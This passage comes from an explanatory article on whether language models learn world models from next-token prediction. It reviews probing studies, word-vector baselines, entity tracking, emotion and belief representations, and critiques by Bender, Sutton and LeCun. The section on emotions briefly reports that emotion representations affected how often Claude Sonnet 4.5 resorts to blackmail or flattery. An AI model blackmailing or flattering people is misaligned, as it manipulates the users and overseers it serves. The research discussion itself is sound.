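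The researchers then extracted explicit rules from the ordinary transformer. At each point in its training sequences, they used the network to test whether a dummy action would be possible, such as one that requires B to have nothing on it. This told them which facts the network treated as true. They compared the facts before and after each action to work out its usual preconditions and effects. A standard planning program that used these rules solved every test problem, including ones with starting states and goals that had not appeared in training.

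The network had learned enough to determine the correct rules, though it couldn't apply them reliably over long sequences. The extraction procedure also helped, because the researchers supplied the list of possible facts and took the most common effect over many sequences, which cancels out occasional errors. When they extracted rules from the long test sequences instead, the resulting plans nearly always failed.

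### Orbits and new tasks

A model that has learned the laws behind its data should more easily learn other tasks that depend on those laws. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a test called the inductive-bias probe. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some patterns over others when several fit the examples.

The test starts with a proposed world model, such as the Othello board, and a set of new tasks that depend only on its state. One task might give every board position an arbitrary score. The researchers adapt the trained network to a few examples of the task, then check the scores it gives other sequences of moves. If two sequences lead to the same board, a network that has learned to use the board state should give them the same score. The researchers repeat this with many small artificial tasks and compare the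 results with what the proposed world model would predict. The test measures which distinctions the network relies on when it learns something new, whereas an ordinary probe looks for a representation at a particular place in the network.

For planets, the proposed world model was Newtonian mechanics. According to Newton's law of gravity, the force between two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r is

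$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where G is a constant. The network learned to predict planets' paths well. But when the researchers adapted it to new tasks, its answers did not follow Newton's law.

A network can predict orbits without this law. Before Newton explained planetary motion, Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and that a line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. These rules predict a planet's path without using the idea of force. Doubling a planet's mass would double the force on it but hardly change its path, because the Sun is so much heavier. Like the coin in the sealed envelope, the planet's mass makes almost no difference to the predictor's data. A model can therefore have a very low loss on orbits and still be unable to predict forces. Even so, the failure is evidence against a strong version of the argument,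 in which good prediction leads a network to the simple law that would also work for related problems.

An ordinary probe would show very little here, even if it found a planet's speed and direction in the network's activations, because you can work out both from two successive positions in the input. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe a more general version of this problem. For many systems with n dimensions, 2n + 1 successive measurements of a single quantity already contain a faithful copy of the system's motion, so finding that copy inside a network doesn't show that the network learned it.

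Vafa and colleagues also found signs that sequence models tend to group states that allow the same next moves. If a network does this when it learns a new task, it may treat two different boards as the same because the same moves are legal on both. These groups would be enough to predict the next move but not the whole game.

The taxi model trained on random walks also groups intersections by their legal turns, but it distinguishes the intersections within each group. When Beckmann and colleagues followed a smaller model through training, it seemed to learn the groups first and the individual intersections later. This resembles the procedure for finding causal states, which also starts with coarse groups and then splits them. The grouping may even help, because if the model confuses two intersections with the same legal turns, its next turn will still be legal. A bias towards such groups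 therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the finer distinctions, although it may mean that a few examples of a new task aren't enough to make the model use them.

### Changing what the model predicts

If next-token training doesn't always produce a coherent map, multi-token prediction might do better. It trains the network to predict several future tokens at once. Two histories with the same next token may diverge later, and this objective directly rewards the network for telling them apart. It also encourages similar representations of histories that lead to the same future.

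Zhong and colleagues found that this second effect can also strengthen false links. Suppose the training data contains two paths, A → C → E and B → D → E. A simple model that predicts two steps ahead learns that both C and D lead to E. When it learns that A leads to E in two steps, it strengthens the link from A to D as well as the correct one from A to C, though A → D never appears in the data. In artificial street networks, a transformer trained to predict four tokens gave this kind of illegal shortcut a probability of about 0.00013, compared with 0.00002 for one trained to predict only the next token. It gave legal moves a total probability of 98.9%, compared with 99.8% for the next-token model.

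To correct this, the researchers also trained the network to predict its own internal states several steps ahead. On the Manhattan shortest paths, with eight tokens, this raised the compression score from 0.11 to 0.14 and the share of valid routes from 99.3% to 99.8%. These gains are modest, and the compression score remained far below 1. The model did worse on one part of the companion test, which checks whether it distinguishes routes to different places.

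Teoh and colleagues' method, in which a network predicts its own next internal vector, gave larger gains on the random walks. All of the models below chose legal next turns 100% of the time on familiar kinds of routes:

| Training objective | Valid routes between unfamiliar points | Compression score | Valid routes with random detours on 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 97.0% | 0.65 | 85% |
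| Several tokens | 98.1% | 0.64 | 95% |
| Next token and next internal vector | 98.7% | 0.71 | 95% |

So the same data could support a more coherent map than next-token training had produced, and the accuracy of the top prediction did not reflect the difference. Beckmann and colleagues also compared next-token training with the next-vector method, using two networks of equal size. With the next-vector method, a probe found the correct next intersection for 95% of legal turns, up from 82%, but the compression score rose only from 0.52 to 0.56. Both networks could identify more than 99% of intersections. Switching from shortest paths to random walks affected the compression score far more than changing the objective did.

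The objective made a bigger difference on tasks that require planning. In one arithmetic puzzle, the network has to combine four numbers to reach a target. To make 24 from 90, 8, 20 and 50, for example, it could calculate 90 × 8 = 720, 50 − 20 = 30 and 720 ÷ 30 = 24. Networks trained to predict the next token solved 33% of puzzles with new targets. Those trained to predict the next vector solved 55%, or 59% when they predicted eight steps ahead. Predicting eight tokens gave nearly the same result, 57%. Most mistakes came in the last step, where a network that had started badly would write a false equation to reach the target. Networks trained on next-vector prediction also solved nearly all of the star-shaped path problems on which ordinary transformers had chosen the first step at random.

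Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, kept prediction as the objective but changed the information available to the network. They built artificial worlds with 1,024 places and a few actions that obeyed a general rule. In one world, moving left and then right always brought you back to where you started. If left took you from place 7 to place 512, you could deduce that right would take you from 512 to 7 without having seen that step. They left 5% of the steps out of training, choosing only steps that could be deduced from the others.

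When the training sequences showed every place along the way, the network learned all the steps it had seen but predicted the missing ones no better than chance. A table with about 1,900 entries predicts every training step perfectly, and the missing steps never occur in training, so learning the rule can't lower the loss any further. Larger networks and more training didn't help.

When the researchers hid the places in the middle of each path, the same networks had to work out the effect of two actions together. They then got an average of 96% of the missing steps right in worlds with three kinds of rule: actions that undo each other, actions whose order doesn't matter, and one action that equals two others in sequence. They still failed on rules such as "repeating this action three times brings you back". They also had trouble with longer deductions. With two-action paths, a transformer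 got 95% of steps right if they followed directly from the training data, but only 49% if it had to deduce another missing step first. With four-action paths, it got 95% of the steps that needed this extra deduction right.

The wording of training sentences had a similar effect on pretrained language models. Detkov and Thomson trained the models further on family relationships from Wikidata, a public database, with the people's names changed. Models trained on sentences such as "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera" almost never worked out unseen facts about grandparents. Models trained on sentences such as "Dana's parent's parent is Vera", which leave out the person in the middle, got 73% right. Neither wording taught the models to reverse "parent" into "child", perhaps because a parent can have several children. In an artificial world where every parent had exactly one child, a transformer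 learned the reversal with 99% accuracy, which fell to 63% when one parent in ten had a second child.

These results may help explain why plain next-token training worked for Othello. A list of moves doesn't include the board position, just as a list of turns doesn't include the intersections, so the network has to keep track of them itself. Ordinary text often states the current situation outright, which lets a model predict the next word without inferring the situation, but it also leaves out many steps that readers can fill in.

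Better internal structure doesn't necessarily mean a lower next-token loss. Teoh and colleagues also trained language models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Compared with training only to predict the next token, next-vector training raised the average score on a set of language tests slightly, from 58.8% to 59.2%. It also raised perplexity from 10.52 to 10.88, an increase in loss of about 0.03 nats per token.

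## What do models of ordinary text represent about people and the world?

Nobody can list everything that is true of the world that ordinary text describes, so researchers test language models on one property at a time. They choose something they can check independently, such as where a city is, when a person died or where someone left a key, and look for it in a model's activations or predictions.

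### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map of the world inside Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion. These were base models, so whatever they contained came from pretraining. The researchers gave a model a name such as "Los Angeles" or "Cleopatra" and recorded its activations at the last token. They then trained a linear probe to predict the place's latitude and longitude, or the date, and tested it on names it hadn't seen. The table shows R², the share of variation that the probe explained:

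| What the probe predicted | Number of names | Llama-2, 7 billion | Llama-2, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location, places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Location, places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Location, places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Year of death, historical figures | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Release date, songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
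| Publication date, news headlines | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

More flexible probes did little better than linear ones. Asking the model for a place's location before giving its name also made little difference, so the model seems to retrieve the location whenever the name appears. That makes sense for a predictor, because almost any later word could depend on where the place is.

The researchers also checked whether the information affects what the model predicts. In the 7-billion-parameter model, they found a single neuron whose activity tracked release dates. They gave the model a sentence saying that a song, film or book was written in "19", and holding the neuron at different values changed the decade the model predicted next. They also switched off individual neurons and recorded where the loss rose most. In a sentence calling Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe,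 switching off one neuron raised the loss on the word "Europe" by 1.97. If that figure is in nats, the model's probability for "Europe" fell to about a seventh of what it had been. But this was the worst-affected context for that neuron, so we can't infer from it how much geography lowers the average loss.

Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a probe can locate places well even if the model has no map. The activations might only mark which country each place is in. The probe could then learn Peru's location from some Peruvian towns and put every other Peruvian town in the middle of the country. To check for this, they left all of one country's places out of the training data and tested the probes on them. They measured error as the share of places whose predicted locations were closer to the tested place's true location than its own predicted location was. Chance would give 0.5. For the largest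 model, leaving the country out raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes tended to put a left-out country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. They call this weak evidence that the model has coordinates of its own.

### The co-occurrence objection

A model might also get its map without understanding geography. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg note that counts of which words appear near each other already contain a rough picture of geography and social structure. They call a map learned only when it isn't already easy to read from the data, and they think it would take more work to show that the maps in language models meet this standard.

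Older programs such as word2vec and GloVe turn these counts into a list of numbers for each word, called a word vector. A word's vector is the same wherever the word appears, so "sharp" has the same vector in "sharp pain" and "sharp suit". In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's analysis on their places and historical figures, using word vectors in place of the language model. He represented each name by the average of its words' vectors. The probes reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for location and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. With Llama-2-7B, he got 0.87 for location and 0.78 for year of death.

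Part of this gap arises because an average of word vectors can't distinguish people or places that share a name. Barenholtz therefore also used vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own vector based on the words around links to it and the articles it is linked with. These are the results for the names that have such a vector:

| Representation | R², latitude and longitude | Median error | R², year of death | Median error |
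|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 and 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 and 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 and 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 and 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors predict year of death about as well as Llama-2 does. They match Pythia's R² on location, but Pythia's typical error is half as large. R² penalises large errors heavily, so it can hide a difference in typical error. The article vectors also have an unfair advantage, because each one belongs to an article about a particular Paris or Henry, while a language model has to infer which one is meant from the name.

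A high R² requires little knowledge of geography. Knowing only which country each place is in, and always guessing the average position of that country's places, would score 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than any of the models. Within countries, Llama-2's predicted latitudes had a correlation of only 0.35 with the true ones, though this was well above GloVe's 0.06. When Barenholtz left whole continents out of the probe's training, every representation did worse than always guessing the average position. This is a harder test than leaving out one country, where the probe can still learn from neighbouring countries.

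Another of Barenholtz's results favours the language model. He removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear function could use to predict the country, then trained a new probe on what was left. Within countries, the new probe's predictions had correlations of 0.55 with true latitude and 0.53 with true longitude, higher than the ordinary probe's. The ordinary probe had probably missed some of this information because differences between countries are so much larger than differences within them. When he also removed whatever the remaining activations shared with the word vectors, the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2's activations therefore contain some information about location within countries, and simple word vectors account for only part of it.

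Barenholtz concludes that a successful probe can't establish that a language model has a world model unless it does clearly better than a probe on word vectors, or does something different in kind. He doesn't claim that language models lack world models. His comparison doesn't weaken the evidence from the neuron experiments, because they concern how a model uses information.

### Why word counts contain a map

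Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how geography and time get into word counts in the first place. They measure the association between two words i and j by approximately

$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i\,P_j}$$

where P_ij is how often the two words appear near each other, and P_i and P_j are how often each appears at all. The association is zero if they appear together exactly as often as chance predicts.

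For the months of the year, the association depends almost entirely on how far apart two months are. January and February are associated about as strongly as June and July. In a table of all twelve months, each row is therefore the row above it shifted by one place. The strongest patterns in any table like this are waves, starting with a cosine and a sine that each complete one cycle a year. Word-embedding programs learn the strongest patterns in the table, so the vector for month m is, up to a constant,

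$$\bigl(a_1\cos\tfrac{2\pi m}{12},\; a_1\sin\tfrac{2\pi m}{12},\; a_2\cos\tfrac{4\pi m}{12},\; a_2\sin\tfrac{4\pi m}{12},\;\dots\bigr)$$

The first two numbers put the months on a circle in calendar order. The later ones add smaller ripples, because the amplitudes a₁, a₂ and so on shrink. By the same reasoning, years should lie along an open curve, and places should have vectors that vary smoothly across the map. A linear probe can combine these waves to recover a date or a position. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in large language models. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the mathematics to other symmetries. For major and minor chords, it derives the circle of fifths, a standard arrangement in music theory.

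Karkada and colleagues then deleted every association between months from a table covering 25,000 words from Wikipedia. The months, excluding May because it is ambiguous, still formed a circle in the right order because other words supplied the missing information. For example, "ski" appears more often with December than with August, and "beach" appears more often with August. A few highly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but the numbers from one to seventeen, which have no season, were not.

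The researchers describe this with a hidden variable t, the time of year. If word i has its peak at time tᵢ, then

$$P(i\mid t) = P(i)\,\bigl(1+g(t-t_i)\bigr)$$

where g is largest when t equals tᵢ and averages zero over the year. Every seasonal word carries a little information about t, so removing a few word pairs hardly matters.

On this account, "mere statistics" and "a model of the world" partly overlap. Seasons affect what people write about, and even a program that only counts neighbouring words picks up the order of the seasons. This supports the argument's first premise, that text depends on the world. But it makes maps and calendars weak evidence for the more ambitious claim about the last part of the loss, because a model can learn them from some of the simplest patterns in text. The same may be true of colour. Gurnee and Tegmark cite 2021 work by Abdou and others in which language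 models' representations reflected how colours look to people. Karkada and colleagues suggest that word statistics could also explain why models arrange hues in a wheel.

### Objects that move

The location of Paris doesn't change, so a model can learn it once. But if someone in a new story takes a key out of a chest, the model has to infer from the story that the chest is now empty. A fixed vector for "chest" can't encode this.

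Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked for this kind of information in BART and T5. Both are older transformers that learned by restoring damaged text, which is a close relative of next-token prediction. The researchers trained them further on two kinds of text. One consisted of instructions for pouring and mixing coloured liquids in beakers, and the other of transcripts from a text adventure game. A probe then had to judge statements such as "the chest is empty" from the activations. An object, or a pair of objects in the game, counted as correct only if the probe got every statement about it right:

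| | Beakers, BART | Beakers, T5 | Game, BART | Game, T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, then trained on the task's text | 75.0% | 75.5% | 95.2% | 96.9% |
| Pretrained only | 69.3% | 74.1% | 91.1% | 94.3% |

Models trained only on the task's text reached at best 62.8% on the beakers and 81.2% on the game. Untrained models with random parameters reached 64.9% and 74.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from pretraining on ordinary text. The researchers also edited the representations, which changed the text the models wrote in predictable ways.

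These percentages overstate what the models represent, however, because a baseline that assumed nothing had changed got 62.7% of the beakers right. Complete situations were also much harder than single objects, and the probe on T5 got every beaker right only 14.3% of the time. According to *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026), Kim and Schuster later showed that most of the reported accuracy came from trivial cases.

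Kim and Schuster designed a stricter test with seven numbered boxes. In an example from *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), Box 0 holds an apple and Box 1 a peach. Someone puts a watch into Box 1, removes a jar from Box 2, and moves the apple to Box 1. The model must then say what Box 1 contains, which is the peach, the watch and the apple. As *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) explains, researchers have to score untouched boxes separately, because a model can get those right by copying the opening description.

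Drożdż and Heilbron report that models trained only on text failed this test entirely, even with 175 billion parameters. GPT-3.5, which had also trained extensively on code, was the first to succeed. Among models with public weights, reliable tracking appeared at 13 billion parameters after training on an extra 500 billion tokens of code. These results seemed to count against the idea that ordinary prose teaches a model to follow a situation. Code might teach this better, since predicting a program's later lines often requires knowing the current value of each variable.

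Drożdż and Heilbron suspected that the box task was the problem because it is more like running a program than reading. They wrote templates for short, readable stories in which people carry up to four objects between places. For base models, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the right and wrong locations as continuations of the text. This is about as close as a test can get to the training task, and it requires no probe.

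Pythia's accuracy rose with every increase in size, from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion. The researchers judged that it matched people at 410 million parameters. People chose the right location 79.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 89% on the simplest stories to 76% on the hardest ones they read. Two newer models of about 70 billion parameters made almost no errors at any level of difficulty. The comparison favours the models in one way, because people had at most 40 seconds to read each story, while a transformer can look back at every word. But the researchers also excluded participants who scored below 50%, which raised the human average.

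The models did about as well when the objects had invented names or made no sense in the scene. Word associations can't explain this, because an invented word has no history of appearing near drawers or shelves. But this test is easier than the boxes test in one way. The question is only where an object ended up, and a model might often answer correctly by finding the last place mentioned with that object, whereas listing a box's contents requires combining several moves. The difference in results may therefore come from the question as well as from the more natural style.

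In the same study, instruction tuning raised the accuracy of the OLMo 2 models by up to 52 percentage points when they had to answer a question in words. It did not raise their accuracy when the researchers compared probabilities instead, and the smallest model's accuracy on that measure fell from 88.5% to 78%. The ability to follow the objects evidently came from pretraining, and the later training mostly taught the models to answer questions.

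### What people feel

Radford's sentiment unit is the oldest clear evidence that models of ordinary text represent something about people, and it is still among the strongest. It emerged in a model trained only to predict characters, and changing it changed the tone of the text the model generated. Newer studies examine far larger models and finer distinctions, but it is harder to tell what their probes have found.

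Barenholtz discusses a 2026 study in which Sofroniew and colleagues examined Claude Sonnet 4.5, a finished product that had much further training after pretraining. The model wrote short stories about characters feeling one of 171 emotions, and was told not to name the emotion or use a synonym. The researchers could predict the emotion from the model's activations, and concluded that the model represents the emotion itself, not just the word for it.

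Barenholtz tried word vectors on similar stories about 12 emotions, written by another model under the same instructions. Averaging a story's word vectors, ignoring word order, identified the right emotion 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 11% for always choosing the most common emotion. Banning a word still leaves related words in the story, so one about a man who faces arrest and has lost his job and his wife can suggest despair without using "desperate". Barenholtz also tested Reddit comments, which weren't written under such a ban. Removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym made the vectors only slightly less accurate.

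Language models showed a clearer advantage over word vectors in a study of pain. Tagliabue and colleagues tested 25 models on sentences such as one describing a knife slicing into a finger. In Barenholtz's comparison, word vectors ranked a painful sentence above a matched control 85% to 88% of the time, and the language models did so 91% to 100% of the time. When the comparison sentence described intense pleasure, the vectors ranked the painful one higher only 66% to 71% of the time, but every language model could distinguish pain from pleasure. The language models seem to distinguish pain from mere intensity better than word associations do.

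A writer's age and education show in their vocabulary, so any attempt to find these traits in a model's activations faces the same difficulty. This is less of a problem for the argument about prediction than it might seem, because a human reader who guesses that a child wrote a letter also relies on the words. A model would be doing more than association if it used the guess, for instance to predict what the writer is unlikely to know. Evidence of this has to come from interventions, such as the one on the sentiment unit. Sofroniew and colleagues report that emotion representations affect Claude Sonnet 4.5's behavior, including how often it resorts to blackmail or flattery. But they studied the finished model, so their result can't show how much of this came from pretraining.

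### What people believe

Predicting a character's actions often requires knowing what that character believes, even when the belief is false. Barenholtz mentions 2024 work in which Zhu and colleagues decoded the beliefs of story characters from language models. He didn't repeat that analysis with word vectors, but one can construct stories on which word vectors would have to fail.

Suppose Anna puts her key in a drawer and leaves the room, and then Ben moves the key to a bag. When Anna comes back, she will look in the drawer. If Ben instead moves the key in front of Anna before she leaves, she will look in the bag. Both stories can be told in the same words, in a different order, so the averages of their word vectors are identical and no probe on those averages could distinguish what Anna believes in each. The key ends up in the bag both times, so her belief can't be inferred from its location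 either. Psychologists call the first version a false-belief test and use it with young children.

A model could still pass by learning the stock pattern that people look for things where they left them. Altering the story slightly can address this. If the room has a glass wall and Anna watches from outside, she knows that the key is in the bag, even though she left before Ben moved it. A model that kept track of what Anna had seen would favour the bag, while one that relied on the pattern would still favour the drawer.

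The best way to use this test to assess the argument about pretraining is to give it to a base model and compare the probabilities of "drawer" and "bag", as Drożdż and Heilbron did for locations. A chatbot's answer is harder to interpret because its later training may have taught it to reason through puzzles step by step, and it may have memorised well-known versions of the test that appear in textbooks and articles.

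## Can text teach the world, or only what people say about it?

A base model that put the right probability on "drawer" would have learned to do so from stories. Some critics think text is the wrong thing to learn from, because even a perfect predictor of text would know how people write about keys, drawers and bears but nothing about the things themselves.

### The octopus on the cable

According to the essay *To Dissect an Octopus*, this debate began with a blog post and a long Twitter argument in 2018. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller then made the critics' case in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), arguing that no system can learn the meaning of language from its form alone. They define form as the marks, sounds or bytes of a text, and meaning as the link between form and what a speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language.

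They imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and sending each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It is superb at finding patterns but has never seen the islands or anything on them. After listening for a long time, it can predict B's replies accurately, so it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well, but when A describes a catapult for coconuts and asks how B's copy turned out, it can offer only vague praise. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has some sticks and asks what to do with them, and the octopus has nothing useful to suggest.

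The octopus fails with the bear partly because it has read so little. A and B had apparently never discussed bears, whereas people have written a great deal about them, including what to do in an attack. Bender and Koller answer that new situations will always come up, however much text there is. But a model that predicts new text well already has to deal with unfamiliar contexts. Experiments are needed to show how well this works for bears and sticks.

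The argument about reference is harder to answer. The octopus might learn that coconuts are round, brown and hard, and still not recognise one that sank past it, because it doesn't know what "round" and "brown" refer to either. A learner that has only text can't learn things that make no difference to the text, as with the coin in the sealed envelope. But if someone showed the octopus which things are round and which are brown, it could use what it had read to identify many other things.

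Bender and Koller also argue that a system that has seen only Java programs, without their inputs and outputs, cannot learn what the programs do. They concede that public code often includes unit tests, which give the expected result of a piece of code, and that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these. But they say its developers would have to equip it to recognise and interpret the tests. That condition seems too strict for a next-token predictor. If the expected result comes next in the file, working out what the code does lowers the loss, even if nobody has told the model what a test is.

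### What a learner can get from assertions

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) study this case mathematically in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. A line of code such as "assert 2 + 3 == 5" states that two expressions have the same value. The researchers imagine a learner that can query whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, and that always gets a true answer. The learner must represent every expression so that two representations match if and only if the expressions have the same value.

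This is possible if each expression has the same value in every context. To represent an expression, the learner goes through all expressions in a fixed order and picks the first one with the same value. "2 + 3" and "10 − 5" might both get the representation "5". The search always ends, because every expression equals itself.

The method can fail when values depend on context. For example, a function f(n) might be true for every whole number n in one language, but in another be true only up to some enormous number and false after that. The learner can ask only finitely many questions before deciding whether "f(n)" always means the same as "true", and f could change at a number larger than any it asked about. No procedure gets the right answer for every language of this kind. Natural language also has expressions whose values depend on context, such as "she".

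The impossibility result rules out only guaranteed success in every case. A person who could only run the function on one number after another would face the same difficulty. A learner that favours simple rules, as Solomonoff's predictor does, could still be right most of the time. The positive result assumes more than ordinary text provides, since text doesn't truthfully answer every question a learner might have. Even complete success would show only which expressions match, not what they refer to.

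### Entailment from word probabilities

People choose what to say, and their choices can reveal more than assertions do. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Three dogs are barking" entails "A dog is barking". In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) assume that speakers tell the truth, try to be informative and avoid wasting words. Such a speaker has no reason to add a sentence that the previous one entails, so she adds it about as rarely as she would repeat herself. For sentences x and y, the test is

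$$\frac{p(x\,y)}{p(x\,\text{end})}=\frac{p(y\,y)}{p(y\,\text{end})}$$

The left side compares how often a speaker says y after x with how often she stops after x. The right side makes the same comparison for a speaker who has just said y. Under the paper's assumptions, the two sides are equal exactly when x entails y.

Suppose that speakers who have said "A dog is barking" repeat it once for every 1,000 times they stop. After "Three dogs are barking", the ratio for adding "A dog is barking" would also be 1 to 1,000. After "It is raining", the same sentence would add new information, and the ratio might be 20 to 1,000. A predictor at the entropy floor has all these probabilities right, so anyone could use it to find out which sentences entail which, even though the predictor had never encountered a dog or rain. The researchers also trained language models on artificial text from speakers of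 this kind and recovered entailments from their predictions.

Real writers are less economical than the theory assumes, because they summarise, explain and draw conclusions. In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried a similar test on real language models and sentences. It detected entailment well above chance on many datasets, though not perfectly, but entailed sentences had relatively high probabilities where the theory predicts low ones. The models' probabilities therefore do contain information about entailment, but the researchers think the theory got the direction wrong because it didn't allow for the redundancy in explanations.

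### Sutton: what people say and what happens

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, makes an objection that doesn't depend on a definition of meaning. In the September 2025 podcast interview *Richard Sutton*, Patel suggested that a model would have to build a world model to emulate trillions of tokens of text. Sutton replied that language models mimic people, who have a model of the world. In his view, language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen.

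Patel answered that in next-token prediction, the model predicts what comes next and then updates on the surprise. Sutton said that the next token is what the model should say, so it is an action rather than the world's response to one. This fairly describes a chatbot writing an answer, but in pretraining the text supplies the next token, whatever the model predicted. Sutton also said that a model of the world has a ground truth because you predict and then see what happens. Pretraining has a ground truth in this sense too, although the only outcome it can check a prediction against is which token comes next.

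Sometimes the next token depends much more on the world than on the writer. If a log reads "At 6 a.m. the thermometer showed", the next number depends on the weather. Tide tables, match reports and experimental results also depend mostly on what happened in the world. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that text is full of descriptions of actions and their consequences, so next-token prediction can implicitly teach several kinds of knowledge. To complete "She dropped the glass and it", a model has to predict the effect of an action. To complete "The glass was in pieces because she had", it has to infer the action from the effect. To complete "The glass was about to fall, so she", it has to come up with a sensible action.

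Reading about other people's actions can still mislead a learner about the effects of its own. Suppose doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients. Medical records will then link the drug with death even if it saves lives. A model that predicts the records well might predict the wrong result if someone gave the drug to a patient chosen at random. Reports of randomised trials would correct this, but only for treatments that somebody had tested. A system that can act and observe the results can run its own trial of an untested treatment.

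A commenter on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* imagines replacing everything a model reads about the origin of life with plausible but subtly wrong theories, and expects the model to repeat them. It probably would, and a person who read only those texts would very likely do the same. But if the training text also included laboratory results that the theories don't fit, the model would need something closer to the truth to predict those results, even though it would still need the wrong theories to predict the theorists' essays. How well it learned what explains the results would depend on how many of them it read and whether they followed a pattern it could find.

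Sutton also complains that language models have no goals and don't keep learning from experience once people are using them. These are objections to language models as complete agents. A model without goals or continued learning could still have learned a lot about the world in pretraining.

### LeCun: how much of the world is in text

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that training on text alone can't produce human-level intelligence because there isn't enough text. In a speech at a summit in India in February 2026, reported in Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, he said that all public text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly what a child takes in through the eyes in four years.

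Yang (2026), on the Chinese news site DoNews, reports LeCun's comparison of the amount of data in a language model's training text with the amount a child takes in through sight. A typical large model trains on about 20 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, which is 60 terabytes, or 90 with 30 trillion tokens. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in four years, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes per second, which comes to 115 terabytes. LeCun rounds both the text and the visual data to about 100 terabytes.

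The same number of bytes can teach a learner very different amounts. The best models' loss of about half a bit per byte means that text compresses to about a sixteenth of its size. Video can shrink even further, because one moment usually looks much like the next. As reported in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, LeCun accepts this redundancy but argues that video is rich in information about how the world works. He has a point, since a learner can learn only from regularities and would learn nothing from random bytes. But writers have already selected and condensed what they saw, so the number of bytes doesn't show which source teaches more. Children who are blind from birth receive none of those 115 terabytes and still learn how objects behave, though they can touch and hear them.

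LeCun's case is stronger on what people never write down. He told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that much human knowledge "has nothing to do with language". One reason text may omit such knowledge is that people rarely state what every reader already knows, assuming they avoid redundancy. Some of it still leaves traces in text. For instance, characters in realistic stories use doors and don't walk through walls. But it is hard to see how text could reveal exactly how tightly to hold an egg. LeCun observes that no robot can yet do what a cat can. This shows how difficult physical control is, but even a robot that knew perfectly how objects behave would need practice with its own motors.

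He accepts that language models are strong in code, mathematics and law, where language itself supports reasoning, but he says they can't predict the consequences of actions. Brown University (2026) reports his view that a system which can do this can use its predictions to plan, and that it will have to learn from images, video, audio and other noisy data. His proposed systems would discard the details of a scene that they could never guess and predict the rest. In a model of photographs, by contrast, unpredictable detail makes up most of the loss.

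LeCun has a financial interest in the question. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build such systems, and Gamble's firm is one of the investors.

### Predicting a writer can be harder than being one

Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text is a different task from writing it, and can be harder. He therefore rejects the claim, often made by critics, that a model trained to imitate human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. A scientist writing up an experiment can look at the results, while a model has to predict them from the description of the method. People make slips without trying, but to predict one, a model has to know which slip the writer is likely to make. People can also spend hours on a passage that the model has to predict token by token, with a fixed amount of computation for each.

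His clearest example is a list in which each line gives a hash and then the text that produced it. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length, such as 64 hexadecimal digits. Computing the hash is easy, but if the function is a good one, there is no known practical way to recover the text from the hash. The writer picks a phrase, computes its hash and puts the hash first, so the predictor has to predict the phrase from its hash.

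Suppose the phrase is one of about a million (2²⁰) that are equally likely. The hash follows from the phrase, so the whole line contains only 20 bits of entropy:

| Predictor | Loss on the hash | Loss on the phrase | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computing power | 20 bits | 0 bits | 20 bits |
| Can't connect hash and phrase | 256 bits | 20 bits | 276 bits |

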